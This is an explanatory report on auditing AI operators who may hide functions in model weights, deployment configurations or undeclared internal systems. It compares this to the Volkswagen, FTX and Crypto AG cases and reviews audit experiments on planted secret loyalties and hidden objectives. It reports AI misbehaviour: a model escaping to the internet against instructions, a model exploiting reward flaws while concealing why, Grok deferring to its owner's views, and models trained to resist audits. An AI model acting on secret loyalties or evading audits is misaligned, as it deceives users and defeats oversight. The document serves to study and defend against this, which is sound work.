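# Auditing an AI operator that keeps a secret master system with hidden functions

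## What is a secret master system, and what can its operator conceal?

A secret master system is a central AI system, run by a company, a government agency or a single person, that outsiders never see in full. It is usually the most capable or least restricted system its owner has. Public products may derive from it, or it may direct other systems. AI companies speak of internal or unreleased models and publish a fair amount about some of them. Auditing becomes hard when the operator conceals what the system can do, whom it serves or that it exists.

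The operator is the company, agency or person that controls the system and decides what others may know about it. A hidden function is a capability, instruction, loyalty, access right or use that the operator knows of and does not disclose. A flaw the operator has overlooked may be just as dangerous, but it is not a hidden function because nobody is concealing it. An auditor can expect the operator's help in looking for such a flaw.

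Suppose a company trains a large language model. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The company makes a restricted assistant by training a copy of the model to refuse certain requests and adding filters and standing instructions. It sells the assistant and keeps the unrestricted original for its own engineers, who use it every day, a practice called internal deployment. Customers can use only the assistant. A regulator then sends an independent auditor to confirm that the assistant has no hidden functions and that the company has disclosed all its systems.

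What an auditor can find depends partly on her access. Black-box access lets her send inputs and read outputs, which is roughly what a paying customer can do. White-box access also lets her examine the model's weights and its internal computation as it produces an answer. This gives her a complete view of only that model, so the company could still hide a function in the software around it or in a system it has never declared.

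### In the weights

The simplest thing to hide in the weights is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The company's assistant might refuse to write attack software unless the user's message contains a certain odd string of words. An auditor cannot test every possible trigger. If a model reads text in pieces drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^40 possible triggers eight pieces long, and an auditor testing a billion a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27 of them.

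A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Their examples of principals include an adversary state and an executive at an AI company. They distinguish secret loyalty from overt loyalty, such as a directive in a developer's published specification of how the model should behave. Customers, journalists and lawmakers can object to a loyalty they can read about. They see a sign that the danger is not purely hypothetical in a deployed model, evidently xAI's Grok 4, that consulted one individual's views before answering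 some politically sensitive questions.

A secret loyalty can be a backdoor, but it can also be much broader. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the research organisation Forethought's summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes the paper's two scales for classifying these loyalties. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to a continuous assessment of context by the model. The second is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from a single pre-specified action to whatever the model judges would serve the principal. An assistant that inserts one known vulnerability into code when it receives a particular password is at the narrow end of both scales. An assistant at the broad end might tilt its advice slightly towards whatever suits the chief executive, and only when it matters, so an auditor would have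 no password to find.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built working examples of narrow secret loyalties for study. Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build examples across the whole range and measure how well existing defences work against them. They also ask which ways of planting a loyalty are practical, whether backdoors survive the training that produces safety classifiers (the models that screen other models' inputs and outputs), and whether anyone can detect and remove a loyalty once it has been planted. Much of this work is easiest for a developer checking whether somebody has tampered with its model. An auditor who suspects the developer needs the same methods, but has to get the weights, training data and records from that developer.

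The position paper's definition of secret loyalty is also broader than the definition of a hidden function. If a foreign state corrupts the training data and the company never notices, the model is secretly loyal but the company is hiding nothing. A harder case is an executive who plants a loyalty without telling the rest of the company. The safety team then assures the auditor in good faith that the model has no secret loyalty. So even if an auditor can establish that the people she spoke to are sincere, she learns only what they believe.

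To clear the weights, the auditor must prove that no input, including inputs nobody has thought of, brings out behaviour that the operator has not disclosed. There are too many possible triggers to test them all, but Kwon and colleagues argue that a loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, which gives defenders something to look for. The auditor can list the people and organisations that could plausibly have arranged the loyalty and check whether the model treats any of them differently from comparable others, though the list may leave out the one responsible.

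### Around the model

Users of a commercial AI product rarely interact with the model alone. The operator writes standing instructions that users do not see, runs classifiers over the traffic, routes some requests to a different model, and gives some accounts permissions that others lack. Each of these changes what the product does without changing the model's weights.

Anthropic's current pair of products shows how large the difference can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those areas, and only vetted individuals and organisations get direct access. The previous versions, from June, had the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and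 Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An auditor who compared the weights behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would find no difference, although one product would help with a cyberattack exercise and the other would not.

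Anthropic disclosed all of that, so it is not a hidden function. Another part of the June launch comes closer. iTnews reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* that Fable 5 also carried an intervention that made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a rival frontier AI. The intervention did not switch users to the older model or notify them. They would have received worse help and been unable to tell that the limit was deliberate. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had described the policy in its system card, though not prominently. The company apologised within days and promised to make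 the safeguard visible. Users could not see the function operating, but an auditor who read the card closely would have known to look for it. If Anthropic had left that passage out, the product would have behaved the same way and the function would have been fully hidden.

An operator can also hide privileged access at this level. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (Transformer, July 2026) describes the "helpful-only" variants that researchers use in evaluations, which lack the guardrails of the public versions, and the worry that someone with access to them could use them for a large cyberattack. In the running example, the hidden function might be just an account that lets the chief executive use the system with the filters off and no record sent to the compliance department.

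For functions of this sort, the auditor must prove that she has the complete configuration: every set of instructions, every routing rule, every classifier, and every account exempt from them. She must also prove that the same configuration runs when she is not there, because operators can change a routing rule far more quickly than they can retrain a model. Most of the evidence she needs is ordinary, such as deployment settings, access lists and logs, but the operator produces all of it.

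### In a system that nobody has declared

The company could also keep hidden functions out of the assistant and use another model for whatever it wants to hide. Then no test of the assistant, however thorough, would reveal the hidden activity.

There is good evidence that operators hold stronger systems than they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her more than two dozen sources, all familiar with the internal debates, are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But neither company disputed the gap in the replies she printed, and Anthropic's spokesperson took the existence of internal models for granted: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills also listed public signs of the gap,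 including an Anthropic mathematician presenting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased research version of Claude. People inside both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and deploy them only internally, so that outsiders could reach them only through products. If those in favor prevail, the arrangement in the running example will become normal.

An operator can disclose a system without releasing it. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) describes an August risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that it was using an internal "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it. The company found Model 2 noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the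 year. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. An operator can therefore declare a system honestly and still be unable to describe fully what it can do.

Disclosure can also be partial or late. In May 2026, OpenAI celebrated the mathematical results of an unreleased model. In July, it revealed that the same model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly. According to Transformer, the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. For much of that time, outsiders knew that the model existed and was good at mathematics, but had no way to learn what it had done.

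The two configurations of Claude and the stronger unreleased models show that Anthropic and OpenAI have the opportunity to hide functions, since outsiders learn about much of what happens at these companies only when the operator chooses to tell them. They do not show that either company has a hidden function. Every company that develops a product has versions it does not sell, and Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models with no intention of releasing them.

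Here the auditor must prove that the operator's list of systems is complete. She cannot count on finding traces of a missing model in the declared ones, so she has to check whether the declared systems account for the operator's use of resources that any AI system needs, such as chips, electricity, money and staff. The many exploratory versions make this harder. If a company trains dozens of models a year, someone has to decide which are important enough to declare, and a loose rule would let an operator leave one out without lying.

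### What a hidden function could be for

Much of the concern about secret loyalties goes back to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that anyone seizing a country needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and that the ability of these people to refuse has been one of the main protections against coups. If AI systems become able to do their work, a small group that controls the systems will no longer need their cooperation, and that protection will be lost.

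A small group could get that control in several ways. Leaders could openly build AI workforces that obey them personally, or keep the most powerful capabilities, such as those in cyber operations or military strategy, to themselves. They could also plant secret loyalties in systems that other people, including armed forces, then adopt in good faith. Secret loyalties matter so much because buyers may not detect them. A government would not knowingly buy military systems that obey a company's chief executive, but it might buy systems that had passed every test and would obey him on one particular day. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a loyalty planted once could also pass into later models without anyone planting it again.

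The argument is conditional at nearly every step. AI systems would have to be good enough to replace soldiers and officials, and their loyalty would have to be broad, durable and discreet, which is much more than the narrow examples that Lamerton and Roger built. The conspirators would also have to get it past colleagues, and AI companies employ many people who would object. That last obstacle is probably weakening fastest. Transformer noted that Claude now writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. With fewer people looking at each change, a strange one is more likely to go unnoticed. This gives an auditor reason to care about who has unrestricted access and whom a model favours, as well as whether it will explain how to make a weapon, although it is not evidence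 that anyone has planted such a loyalty.

### Which secrets an operator may keep

Operators have good reasons for much of their secrecy. Weights are extremely valuable and easy to copy, and Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities to train competing models. If a company published the exact conditions under which its classifiers fire, it would help people get around them. Secrecy also protects personal data. Anthropic keeps all traffic for its Mythos-class models for 30 days to help it detect attacks, and records every time a person looks at it. Giving an auditor those traffic logs would let them read customers' conversations.

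Each of these reasons supports limits on who may see something and under what conditions. An operator can protect trade secrets by having the auditor work on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement, and it can protect personal data by redacting the logs or letting her query them without copying them. None of these reasons justifies giving her a false inventory or showing her a configuration that customers never encounter. A workable test is whether the auditor knows what she has not seen. If she knows that a system exists and that she may not examine it, she can report this in her findings and readers can discount them accordingly. If the operator conceals the system, she may unknowingly sign a false conclusion.

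An operator might reasonably object that disclosing a system's existence can tell competitors how far along the company is. But the disclosure of Model 2 suggests that the harm can be modest. Anthropic gave it a placeholder name, described its uses in general terms and kept the technical details private. An operator unwilling to disclose even that much publicly could still disclose it to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

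The test gives a less reassuring result for governments, because an agency can lawfully classify a system, and anyone who tells an uncleared auditor about it may be committing a crime. Such secrecy can be legitimate and still completely defeat the audit, unless the state appoints an auditor with the clearance to examine the system and enough independence to report what she finds.

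## How have hidden functions been discovered before?

Companies and governments hid functions in cars, software and cipher machines long before large language models existed. Three of those cases are public in unusual detail because prosecutors or journalists obtained emails, code or internal histories. A fourth case, from July 2025, concerns a chatbot, though nobody has shown that its operator meant to hide anything.

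### Volkswagen

To sell a new model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own. Much of the evidence comes from a laboratory test. The car drives in place on a set of rollers called a dynamometer, following a published sequence of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that publishing the exact conditions lets an independent party run the test fairly, but also lets a manufacturer write software that recognises the test.

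Volkswagen wrote diesel engine software with a hidden function that ran the emissions controls properly during a test and cut them back on the road. In the statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that supervisors in engine development realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and attract enough buyers. Engineers working for them then designed the function. In May 2006 one engineer warned colleagues by email that an early version was "pure" cycle-beating and that they absolutely could not use it like that. In November a supervisor approved the project anyway and told the people in the room, in substance, not to get caught.

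Contag and colleagues later worked out how the function operated. It was labelled the "customer-specific acoustic condition" in the engine's software. When the car started, the software put the engine in its clean mode if temperatures and air pressure were within very wide limits. It then tracked how far the car had travelled and how long it had been since the car began to move. For each known test, the software held two curves, giving the least and the most distance a car following that test could have covered at any moment. Later versions held seven such pairs. Once the distance fell outside all the pairs, the car could not be following any of those tests, and the software switched to the dirtier settings. Staying in clean mode too long on the road only reduced the car's performance somewhat, whereas switching too early on the rollers would have made it fail the test.

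The inspectors therefore saw a car that complied, and their measurements were accurate. The law already required Volkswagen to describe every device that altered the emissions controls, but its staff signed an application that left this one out.

Researchers discovered the gap between Volkswagen's road and laboratory emissions while looking for clean diesel cars. Road measurements in Europe had found high NOx emissions, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team at West Virginia University. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted tests of diesels sold in America to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove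 them in California through cities, on highways and over hills. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times. In the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, both below the limit of about 0.043. The third car stayed at or below the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hills.

This large discrepancy did not prove fraud, and Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. CARB then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. Volkswagen's engineers gave false explanations, such as driving patterns, and offered repairs. One software update that the company described as an improvement made the deception more precise. It recognised a test by checking the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Contag and colleagues found this change in software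 dated December 2014, when CARB was already investigating.

Regulators pressed Volkswagen by threatening to withhold the certificate for its 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB that would have kept the function secret. At the meeting the next day, an employee disobeyed and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted to the device on 3 September, about nine years after its engineers began work on it. By then it had sold about 585,000 cars with such software in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*, the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty.

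Volkswagen's first admission was incomplete. In March 2015, Audi had told CARB that its larger 3.0-litre engine did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the new model a day later. On 2 November, two months after admitting the first device, Volkswagen publicly denied that the larger engine contained forbidden software. Audi conceded on 19 November that it did, and admitted further elements in 2016. An auditor who obtains one admission therefore still has to check the rest of the product.

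### FTX and Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded on it. An exchange normally refuses withdrawals that an account cannot cover, and it liquidates (forcibly sells) a trader's positions when losses have used up the collateral. FTX exempted Alameda from both rules.

The details came out at Bankman-Fried's criminal trial in October 2023. Gary Wang, a co-founder of FTX who had pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that he and the engineering chief, Nishad Singh, wrote code that let Alameda's balance go below zero. Fortune (2023) reported that no other trader had that privilege. Prosecutors also showed the jury the code. Citation Needed's *The FTX trial, day four* describes screenshots in which Singh adds a field called allow_negative to the customer database and exempts accounts with that flag from the withdrawal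 check. The flag entered the code on 1 August 2019, and Wang later exempted the same accounts from liquidation.

Morris, in *Alameda Research used customer funds as early as 2019, Gary Wang testifies*, dates the change to 31 July, the same day Bankman-Fried posted that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". Wang also described a line of credit that grew from $1 billion to $65 billion, according to Courthouse News. At times Alameda's negative balance was larger than FTX's revenue, which meant the fund was drawing on other customers' deposits.

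Outside accountants audited FTX's accounts for 2020 and 2021 without exposing the exemption. Auditors of accounts mainly check whether the reported figures are fair at a particular date, so they can miss a rule in the software that lets one customer's balance fall almost without limit. The debts could also be hard to find. Forkast's *Alameda had US$65 bln credit, says FTX co-founder Gary Wang* reports that one account, which Bankman-Fried had said belonged to a "Korean friend", was a sub-account of Alameda with a balance of minus $8 billion. Anyone who added up only Alameda's main accounts would have missed that debt.

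Testing the exchange would not have helped much either. An inspector who opened an account and tried to overdraw it would have seen the check work, because it did work for everyone except Alameda. To find the exemption, she would have had to log in as Alameda or examine the code or the customer database. The same difficulty applies to the hypothetical chief executive's account described earlier, which has the filters off.

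The exemption lasted more than three years. Then customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Wang and Singh had known about the flag from the start, but they explained it in court only after the company had failed and they had pleaded guilty. As a cooperating witness, Wang had a reason to tell prosecutors what they wanted to hear. The dated changes in the code are better evidence because they do not depend on his honesty or memory.

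### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970. The two agencies jointly operated Crypto AG and rigged its machines so that they could easily break the codes of the governments that used them. More than 100 countries bought the machines, according to Kornbluh (2020) of the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington.

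A buyer who tested a Crypto AG machine would have seen a message go in, unreadable text come out, and the original reappear at the other end, as expected. The weakness helped only an eavesdropper who knew about it, and the buyer could not observe the eavesdropping. A road test helped with Volkswagen because instruments could measure the extra NOx at the tailpipe, but a Crypto AG machine in ordinary use gave its owner no comparable signal. The buyer could have asked a skilled cryptographer to analyse the design, but a government able to do that well had less reason to buy its machines from a foreign company.

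At least one Crypto AG employee, the engineer Peter Frutiger, worked out the secret. He had long suspected that the company was collaborating with German intelligence. He travelled to Damascus several times to deal with complaints about the company's products, and apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. According to The News' *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, a reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, complained in 1977 that Syrian diplomatic traffic had become unreadable, and Crypto AG's chief executive fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him quiet on the payroll.

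Outsiders had suspicions too. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020) notes that the Soviet Union and China avoided Crypto AG's products and that the Baltimore Sun had reported on the arrangement earlier. Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the backdoor had long been known and that the documents were new. The Crypto Museum explains that officially released papers had been too heavily redacted to settle the matter.

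Proof became public in February 2020, half a century after the Munich agreement, when Miller (2020) published *'The intelligence coup of the century'* in the Washington Post together with German and Swiss broadcasters. Miller told NPR that he had obtained a classified CIA history and that the German broadcaster ZDF had a similar account from the BND. The two agencies' accounts are strong evidence that the operation took place, but weaker evidence of how well it worked, because both agencies have an interest in remembering it as a triumph.

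### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the chatbot model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views. The reasoning that the model displayed to users said openly that it was considering them. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, paid $22.50 for an account and asked in one line which side the model supported. He reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt and could read the search query, which asked for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

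The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok 4 was "not officially instructed to follow Musk's views". An inspector who read only the model's standing instructions would therefore have missed its dependence on those views. Users could see the dependence in its behaviour only because xAI had chosen to display the model's searches and reasoning.

xAI responded within a week. In the statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that it was Grok 4 and that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the instructions and published them. The new text told the model not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements, and said that a fix to the underlying model was on its way.

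On this account, nobody planted anything, and the model drew a bad inference from knowing who made it. This is plausible, because Willison's question asked the model to take a side, and an operator planting a secret loyalty would be unlikely to want a search for the owner's name to appear on the screen. But the account comes from an interested party, and no independent investigator has published an examination of the training data or internal messages that could confirm it, so intent was not established either way. The episode shows that a model on general sale can defer to its owner, but not that an operator has hidden such deference on purpose.

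After the repair, outsiders could check that the searches had stopped, but they could not easily check whether the model's weights still leaned towards Musk's opinions even when it did not search. Users would have had a harder time noticing that kind of deference than the searches in the first place.

### What each route can reveal

The Grok behaviour lasted days before it became public, the FTX exemption about three years, Volkswagen's software nine years and Crypto AG's secret ownership fifty. How visible each was to ordinary users seems to explain much of the difference. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and all of them were eventually discovered. Undiscovered functions might have lasted longer, or be of a kind that none of these methods of discovery can reveal.

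Measuring the cars in real use worked because NOx had a legal limit, an instrument could measure it, and the researchers could take the cars away and drive them. The measurements showed that emissions on the road differed from those in the test, but the cause remained unknown until Volkswagen admitted it. Measurement would have revealed much less about Crypto AG's machines, which leaked secrets without producing anything a customer could observe.

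In the three older cases, insiders knew or strongly suspected the truth, sometimes for years. Volkswagen engineers objected to their supervisors in 2006 and again when colleagues proposed the steering-wheel check, but the supervisors overruled them. By the time an employee spoke to CARB, the regulators already had road measurements and were threatening to block the next year's cars. Insiders can explain a function that outsiders have only glimpsed, but an auditor who relies on them has to give them someone safe to tell, which is a matter for whistleblower law.

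FTX's collapse exposed its hidden function because the function had lost money that other people wanted back. A model that secretly favours its owner's interests might never cause a shortage that customers notice, and could even be profitable. For FTX's customers, the discovery also came too late to prevent the loss.

Leaked or compelled records gave the fullest picture in all three of the older cases, but such records exist only if somebody wrote things down and kept them. In July 2012, Volkswagen engineers used a document to show two senior supervisors how the test-detecting software worked, and each supervisor told them to destroy the document. An auditor therefore has reason to ask at the start for records to be preserved, before she knows which ones matter.

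Reading an AI's visible reasoning was the fastest way to discover hidden functions and took by far the fewest resources. It is also the method an operator controls most, since the operator can stop displaying the reasoning or show only a summary.

### Code can be read line by line, weights cannot

Once investigators had Volkswagen's software, they could find the hidden function. *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), a talk presenting Felix Domke's analysis of the engine software, credits much of the progress to files that describe what the software's variables mean. Contag and colleagues used similar files and technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. They built a program that looks for pairs of curves describing an emissions test and ran it on 926 versions of engine software. It flagged a potential defeat device in 406. They estimated that scanning the software was at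 least a hundred times faster than testing cars on a dynamometer.

Reading code also has limits. The researchers' program looked for tricks of the kind Volkswagen used, so it could not detect a different function that they found by hand in a Fiat 500X. That function reduced one form of NOx treatment 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, by which time many emissions tests would have ended. The researchers would also have learned very little from the name "acoustic condition" without the leaked documents. Still, the instructions were in the code and could be read. At FTX, the relevant field had a name that described what it did, and the version history recorded who had added it and when.

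A language model's weights contain no such instructions, so an auditor can't search them for a field like allow_negative. Training adjusts the weights together, and a secret loyalty could be spread across many that also help the model write poetry or fix software. Comparing two versions of a program shows which lines an engineer changed, but retraining a model can change most of its weights at once, whether or not the purpose is innocent. Researchers have partial methods for examining a model's internal computation, and the next section discusses how much those methods can reveal.

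Road testing also works less well on AI models. Volkswagen could not see that researchers were driving two of its cars around California. A company that runs its model only on its own servers receives every question an auditor asks, so it may be able to recognise her account and answer differently. There is also no agreed limit on how far a model may favour the chief executive, and no instrument that measures it, so the auditor has to choose comparisons and decide how large a difference should worry her.

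The older cases are a much better guide to auditing the software around a model than the model itself. Routing rules, account permissions and filters are mostly ordinary code and settings, so a skilled auditor could spot an exemption like Alameda's in an afternoon if the operator gave her the right files.

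## What can an auditor find by testing and inspecting a model?

An auditor can question a model, look at its internal computation while it answers, train it further, or read its training data. To learn how well these methods work, researchers have planted hidden functions in models and asked people or AI agents to find them. The researchers know what they planted, so they can count how often the auditors find it. All of this assumes that the operator has handed over the same model that it uses, which the auditor has to confirm separately.

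### How many tests are enough?

If a hidden function appears on a fraction p of the inputs an auditor might try, and she picks inputs independently at random, the probability that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, she needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of seeing the function at least once. If the function appears on one input in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 tests, which a script could run overnight.

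If the 30,000 tests reveal nothing, she can say with 95% confidence that the function appears on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs of the kind she tested. But that rate depends on which inputs she chose. An assistant that favours the operator's chief executive only when it advises government ministers might do so in half of those conversations and never in a million exam questions. If the function appears only after a password that isn't in her test inputs, the rate is zero and no number of these tests will reveal it.

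The formula also assumes that she recognises the function when she sees it. No single answer would reveal a slight bias. Suppose the assistant often has to choose between two equally good suppliers, and picks the one owned by the operator's chief executive 52% of the time. She would need about 5,000 such choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from luck at the usual 5% significance level, and she would first have to think of testing suppliers.

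Auditors with only black-box access depend heavily on guesses like these. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that such audits are unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that typical tests don't reveal. They add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They recommend white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An operator worried about theft could let the auditor run any analysis on the weights but prevent her from copying them.

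*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence of how the system behaves. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. Outputs come from the model itself, so they are useful evidence even when a document misdescribes it. But the auditor sees only the outputs she thought to ask for.

### Questioning a model with a planted loyalty

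*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* measures how much an auditor can learn just by questioning a model. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician in the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act in about 70% of test conversations. When the researchers substituted a different politician, the rate was at most 1%.

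They then questioned the models in five ways:

- asking directly about hidden loyalties;
- writing the opening words of an incriminating answer and letting the model finish it;
- doing the same with the opening of a private planning note;
- dropping the conversational format and letting the model continue a piece of plain text;
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation, in case it asked itself something revealing.

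For each method, the researchers ran ten prompts three times each. They repeated this for auditors at five levels of knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty. Auditors at the third level also knew what activated the loyalty, those at the fourth knew who benefited from it instead, and those at the fifth knew both.

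After the researchers checked every flagged answer by hand, the detection rate for auditors who did not know the beneficiary was 0% with every method and model, even when the auditors knew what activated the loyalty. Each cell of the experiment had only 30 answers, too few, by the 3/p rule, to rule out a detection rate below about 10%. But the three levels without the beneficiary's name add up to 450 answers per model with no detections, so the true rate is probably very low. Knowing which politician was the beneficiary helped only a little. The best result was 17% (five of 30 answers), from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly, and many combinations of method and model still scored zero.

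Automated questioning had similar trouble. The researchers used Petri, an AI agent that holds long test conversations with a model and scores them. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three loyal models. But it also appeared in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before anyone had planted a loyalty in it, so an auditor who saw only the transcripts could have accused an innocent operator.

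Comparison with other politicians reduced this problem. In one check with both facts known, the 7-billion-weight model showed the behaviour in 18% of answers for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. This supports working from a list of possible beneficiaries. However, the number of conversations needed grows quickly, because the auditor has to pair every suspect with every condition that might activate the loyalty. With 100 suspects, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, she would need 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a brute-force search impractical. I expect an audit of a company to be somewhat easier, since the obvious suspects are its leaders, main investors and home government, but the auditor would still have to guess a condition close to the real one.

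The planted loyalty also activated less reliably in conversations that differed from the researchers' test set. That made it harder to find, but it would also make it less useful to a plotter. A broad loyalty that influences thousands of decisions would give an auditor more chances to notice it.

### Looking at the model's internal computation

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Interpretability tools are meant to make these understandable to people. The simplest is a probe. To build one, a researcher records the model's activations on two kinds of examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fits a formula that separates them. She can then apply the formula to the activations for new answers to see which resemble those for dishonest statements.

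A sparse autoencoder is more open-ended. It breaks activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of content. The researcher reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and infers what it probably represents. When the model does something odd, she checks which features are active, then turns a suspicious one up or down. If the odd behaviour changes too, that is much better evidence that the feature is a cause than its presence alone.

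*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried these methods. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training. The model had learned of 52 fictional flaws in the scoring, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and exploited them even when the results were silly. The group also trained it not to reveal why. Four teams of researchers, who knew at first only that something was wrong, then had to explain the behaviour and list all the flaws.

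Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the flaws. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and points out that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. An operator who had planted a function could also remove such documents before the audit.

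The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active features and found one connected with the documents about flawed scoring. The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, which weakened the initial impression that they had extracted something the model would not reveal.

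Interpretability was more useful when the auditor started from an odd answer. Searching the data for text similar to an omelette recipe that included chocolate turned up only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote that recipe represented flawed scoring, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. An auditor could use the same approach on the biased advice about suppliers. If a feature representing the chief executive were active when nobody had mentioned him, and the advice became balanced once she suppressed that feature, she would have a serious finding.

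However, these tools generally examine the model while it processes text. If the text does not include the trigger, the features that respond to it may never become active. Features can also be ambiguous, because a feature for the chief executive will be active whenever a user asks who runs the company.

### Which tools help most?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a much larger set of models. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and trained the models to resist admitting it. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

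With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for plain text, had the audited model continue them, and passed everything to the agent. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the more effective training against admissions.

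How researchers had trained a model mattered at least as much as the tool. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor usually doesn't know which group an operator's model resembles, and a dishonest operator would choose the training that is hardest to detect.

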